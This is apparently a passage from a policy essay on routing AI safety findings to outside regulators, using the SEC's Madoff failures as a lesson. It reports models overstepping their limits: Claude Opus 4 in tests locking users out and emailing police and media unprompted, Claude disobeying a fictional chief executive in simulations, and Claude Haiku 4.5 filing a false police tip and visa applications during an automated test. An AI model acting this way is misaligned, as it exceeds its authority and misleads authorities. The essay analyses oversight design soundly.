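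The weak point of an automatic system is whoever controls its settings. Between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no flags reached a reviewer. An outsider who asked for a sample of dismissed flags from those platforms would have received none. She could detect a failure like this by submitting a fake harmful session every week and checking that the flag reached her.

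The most robust arrangement would probably use all three, with the safety lead filing the finding, a program sending the notice, and the evaluator checking that it arrived. Wei and Heim also favour several sources of reports, because different people know about different incidents and can corroborate one another.

### Could the AI model report it?

As AI agents do more of a company's work, a model may be the only witness to some of what happens there, and unlike an employee, it can't be fired for reporting it.

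In tests, some models have contacted the authorities without being directly asked to. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged Claude to take initiative. According to a passage quoted by the technology site BGR, Opus 4 frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and the police. Earlier models had done this too, but less readily. Anthropic warned that the model could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions that encourage initiative.

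Other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author knew of no case outside tests. Many software developers were furious. VentureBeat quotes one who wrote "Nobody likes a rat" and another who believed the behaviour was illegal. This anger gives AI companies a commercial reason to discourage the behaviour.

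A more recent experiment involved a closed loop at an AI company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (July 2026) described simulations by Anthropic researchers in which Claude disobeyed a fictional chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle about a safety concern. Researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, so the results show that a model can behave this way but not how often it would. The lead researcher still thought they exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

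Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidelines have discouraged models from reporting on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that AI whistleblowing could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society is not ready for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, in a late 2025 version, tells models not to take on goals of their own, such as enforcing laws or morality.

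This caution seems right. If a model were as accurate as the monitor in the example and reported every suspicion directly, one company's agents would send the authorities about 100 false accusations a day. A model may also see only one conversation or a few files, so someone who wanted to harm a rival could stage the evidence.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false tip that reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026 came from a test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms.

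One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July Claude filled in the site's form as if it were a witness, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

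Claude does not seem to have been trying to expose anyone. Anthropic thinks Claude was only writing example content for the task. But the police could not tell from the form whether the text was an example or real testimony. If AI models ever report wrongdoing, their reports will need to identify the model and the company running it, and the recipient will need a way to confirm both.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the date of the notification. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. But Novaknown points out that the company shut down the automated test on the day it found the tip. It evidently knew enough by then to send the police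 a one-line notice and follow up with the details.

A faster notice would have saved at most nine of the 81 days, and California's 15-day limit would have allowed those nine days even if it had applied. The rest of the delay came from Anthropic not checking sooner. It had started reviewing old test transcripts in July but left the tests it considered lower-risk until last. According to Novaknown, Claude submitted 19 of its 20 visa applications to the State Department in August, while the tip was still unread. If Anthropic had found the tip within a week, it might have fixed its tests before then.

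Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact", though in Philadelphia this was largely because of a spam filter.

A company could still use what its models detect without letting them contact the police. A model that detected something alarming could flag it to the company's monitoring layer, and the flag would go into the same log that the outside evaluator samples. A person would then check the flag before anyone made an accusation, and if the company's staff wrongly dismissed it, the evaluator might find the mistake.

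## Who should receive the report, and what must happen next?

Once a finding leaves an AI company, an outside recipient has to read it, understand it and decide what to do. If the recipient decides to do nothing, it has become a second decider. The SEC, the American financial regulator, failed in this way for sixteen years while Bernard Madoff defrauded investors of billions of dollars.

### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

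Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. He told clients that their steady returns came from trading shares and options, but he made up the trades. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency hadn't caught him. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) lists six substantive complaints that the SEC had received since June 1992. One arrived in several versions between 2000 and 2005. The last version was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and gave about 30 warning signs.

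The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations. But its staff never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party, which Kotz's experts considered the most important step. In 1992, when they wanted records from the central depository for American shares, they got them from Madoff instead of the depository. In a later examination, they drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. Investigators did ask that body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, but took no further steps after learning that he held none. Staff often caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations.

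A recipient can be honest, independent and legally powerful and still fail to uncover wrongdoing. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that personal or financial ties influenced the SEC's work, or that senior officials interfered. But the teams were inexperienced, and the examiners' office had no formal procedure for handling tips.

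The examinations also made the fraud worse. Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors, who were reassured that the SEC had looked and found nothing. An AI company could similarly tell customers that it had reported a finding to the government and heard no objection. Several private firms with no power to demand documents saw the same warning signs in Madoff's case and decided not to invest.

### Possible recipients

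A good recipient is independent of the company, has staff who can judge a finding, can act on it, and can keep it secret. No existing body does well on all four.

**A board committee or trust** can keep a finding confidential and may be able to overrule management. But a board has often helped make the decision that the finding calls into question. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but has no duty to tell anyone else about the finding.

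**A state agency** is outside the company. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and from 2027 it must publish an annual anonymised report on the incidents. But it mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and it cannot stop a release or seek penalties itself.

**A national AI institute** has the right kind of staff. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it. Earlier in 2026, the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before,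 but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

CAISI is also small and exposed to political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent director, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the move will bring the centre more money and attention.

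Transformer reports the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The centre has still published some work since then, as NIST, its parent institute, lists later guidance and an assessment of a Chinese model released in August. But a recipient that needs permission to publish can't promise to tell the public how it handled a finding.

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISSI's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding vulnerabilities in their models. It has no direct regulatory powers either, though it has close ties to the government bodies that do.

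**The EU AI Office** has the strongest powers, though its enforcement record is still short. It can demand information, test models itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, with fines for refusing. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and administrators.

**A legislature** can issue subpoenas and hold hearings, but it has few AI specialists, and many of its members talk to reporters. It would be better at overseeing the report's main recipient than at reading attack transcripts. In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing, a change it could notice because the centre had published before.

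**The public** includes many independent experts, but telling the public means telling attackers and rivals too.

| Recipient | Independent of the company? | Technical staff | Power to act | Can it keep a secret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee or trust | Partly | Usually few of its own | May overrule management | Yes |
| California's emergency agency | Yes | AI is not its specialty | Little; the attorney general can seek fines | Yes |
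| CAISSI | Yes, but not of the White House | Strong but few | None of its own | Probably |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Strong, and over three times as many | None of its own | Probably |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Moderate | Strong | Yes, by law |
| Legislature | Yes, but partisan | Few | Subpoenas and new laws | Poorly |
| The public | Yes | Many outside experts | Pressure and lawsuits | No |

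The best recipient is probably a technical institute paired with a regulator that has legal powers. In the United States, one should be a federal body and the other a state body, so that the White House does not control both.

### Who watches the recipient?

If the recipient might not act on a report, appointing a supervisor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the supervisor can also decline to act, and so can the supervisor's supervisor. A design can't end this regress, but it can ensure that burying a finding would take several people with different employers, and that someone would be likely to notice.

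Sending each finding to two recipients at once helps only if they are different enough to make different mistakes. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Both focused on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders and missed the Ponzi scheme. Suppose two recipients each miss half of all serious findings. A quarter of the findings will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but half will if they make the same mistakes. Each notice should name both recipients so that they can compare what they have done.

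Recipients should also be **required to acknowledge and answer** each report. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) recommended that examiners vet every tip within 30 days and start any examination within 60. It also recommended that the SEC record why staff did or didn't act on each tip, and who decided. The EU's whistleblower directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to say what they have done.

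Those deadlines are too slow for a model due for release on Friday, but an AI office could move faster because it would have much less to read. In 2009 the SEC was receiving hundreds of thousands of complaints, tips and referrals a year. The careful decider in the earlier example declines 19 findings a year, so six such companies would send about 114 refusals a year, or roughly two a week. If checking each refusal took one specialist two weeks, the office would need about five specialists.

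A reply should state what the recipient checked for itself. Otherwise an official could accept the company's explanation, as the SEC accepted Madoff's, and still answer on time. For an AI finding, an independent check might mean repeating the test.

Recipients should publish counts of the findings they received, answered, refused to act on, and still have open. Companies should number their notices and publish how many they sent. If a company sent 19 notices and the recipient received 17, the recipient could use the notice numbers to identify the missing two.

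Counts of activity can mislead, though. The SEC could truthfully have reported five inquiries into Madoff, which would have looked diligent, but it never independently verified his trades. The published figures therefore need to include the number of independent checks.

Even a count of findings can reveal which company is involved. If only one company is about to release a model and the office reports one serious finding that month, rivals can guess whose it is. The office could publish combined quarterly totals for all companies, and each company's figures a year later.

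### Notice, contents and evidence

Separating a finding into three parts makes most arguments about secrecy easier to resolve. The first part is the notice that the finding exists. The second is the contents, which are the result, the safety team's recommendation and the decider's reasons. The third is the supporting evidence, which is the material someone would need to check the result or, in a bad case, to repeat the attack.

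| | In the water-plant case | Who sees it at once | Who sees it later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | "Serious security finding, number 12; release planned within seven days" | Both recipients and the embedded evaluator | The public, as part of a count |
| Contents | Six successes in twenty attempts; advice to delay for a month; the safety officer's answer | Named readers at both recipients, and the evaluator | The public, in summary, once there is a fix |
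| Evidence | Transcripts, the steps of the attack, access to the model | The evaluator and two or three specialists, at the company's offices | Other specialists, if the two sides dispute the result |

The evidence should normally stay at the company because every extra copy could leak. If five offices each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would give full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and shorter or redacted versions to everyone else.

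A company that keeps the evidence might alter it, so the notice can include a digital fingerprint of the memo and test files. This is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits even a comma. The code reveals almost nothing about their contents, but a specialist who later opens the files can recalculate it to check whether they have been changed.

Findings that would help a competitor need different treatment. Suppose a company finds that its models have doubled the speed of its own research. Publishing this may not reveal a way to attack anything, but the number and the methods behind it would be valuable to a rival. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend high-level summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. For example, a company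 could publish the relative growth in its computing power without giving the number of chips. It could also tell auditors immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

Private disclosure can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices alarming, but that risk is a reason to have the channel and doesn't justify redactions. Anthropic's agreement with METR also allows redactions of commercially sensitive material, and a government recipient should see what the company has removed from the public version.

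The reason for secrecy also determines when it should end. A finding that would help attackers becomes safer to publish once the company has fixed the flaw. A commercial secret loses value as rivals catch up, so a fixed period of perhaps six months makes more sense for it. If the company wants longer, the recipient should decide whether to allow it.

### One finding, day by day

Suppose a law applies this design to the invented company and names a national AI institute and a state regulator as the recipients. The safety team finishes its water-plant memo on a Friday, a week before the planned release. The deadlines below are illustrative, and nobody has tested the combination.

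| When | What must happen | Borrowed from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | The team files its memo in a log that the safety officer cannot edit | The SEC's rule that stockbrokers keep electronic records that nobody can overwrite, or that show every change |
| Monday | A notice reaches both recipients; if the evaluator has no copy by evening, she sends her own on Tuesday | The auditor's one-day deadlines in Section 10A |
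| Tuesday | Both recipients acknowledge the notice | The EU whistleblower directive, with a shorter deadline |
| Wednesday | The safety officer accepts or refuses the advice in writing; without an answer, she cannot release the model | Ministerial directions |
| Thursday | Any refusal goes to both recipients with the memo and her reasons; she can add comments but not change the memo | The inspector general's seven-day letter |
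| Friday, before release | The institute sends a first reply, with reasons | The Transportation Secretary's written response to the Safety Board |
| Day 30 | Both recipients send full replies that describe what they checked | The 30-day limit for vetting tips that the SEC accepted after Madoff |
| End of the quarter | Both recipients publish their counts, including overdue replies | The judiciary's list of unanswered coroners' reports |

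The notice goes out on Monday, before the safety officer has answered, because six successes in twenty attempts exceeds the threshold of five set by an outsider. On Wednesday she refuses to delay, citing the customer filter and the worse flaw in the old model.

On Thursday a specialist at the institute reads the memo and her answer. The specialist asks the embedded evaluator to repeat the test with the filter on, and overnight the model succeeds in two of twenty attempts. On Friday morning the institute replies that it supports the team's advice and that the filter helps but does not solve the problem.

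The safety officer can still release the model, but doing so is now more expensive for the company because victims could show in court that the company knew the filter was leaky. In the earlier example, a known warning made a month's delay cheaper than release. If the company released the model anyway, the institute could warn water companies without explaining the attack, and the state regulator could start investigating.

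Suppose instead that the model had failed all twenty times with the filter on. The institute might reasonably close the case, but its reply should give the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time still has a 12% chance of failing twenty times in a row.

### Where the design could still fail

The institute has one day to read the refusal and check it. If the team had finished its tests two days before the release, there would have been no time. A law could fix this with a short automatic hold on the release, like the stop on spending when an English council runs out of money. Frequent holds would be too disruptive, so it would make sense to limit them to findings that cross a threshold set outside the company. The hold would also need an end date, or a slow office could block a release by never replying. But then a company could wait for an overworked office to miss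 that date.

The specialist might also have believed the explanation about the filter and not asked for a test. She would then have to say in her reply that she had checked nothing, and the state regulator would receive a copy. The regulator could object, but if it had no AI specialists, it might assume that the institute knew best.

Both recipients could also be under pressure. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a federal office that slows one down, and a state that collects a lot of tax from AI companies may not want to upset them. Published counts would help only if a legislature or a newspaper read them and asked about the refusals.

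The hardest failure to prevent is that the safety team never writes the memo, because this would happen before the first deadline and every step depends on the memo. The safety officer could discourage the team from writing it by telling them she prefers to hear bad news by phone. The testing software could send results straight to the log, which would preserve the six successes but not the team's advice to wait a month. The evaluator might hear about that advice from the team and ask for it in writing. If nobody told the evaluator, the institute would see a test score above the threshold and might never learn that the people who ran the test had wanted to delay the release.
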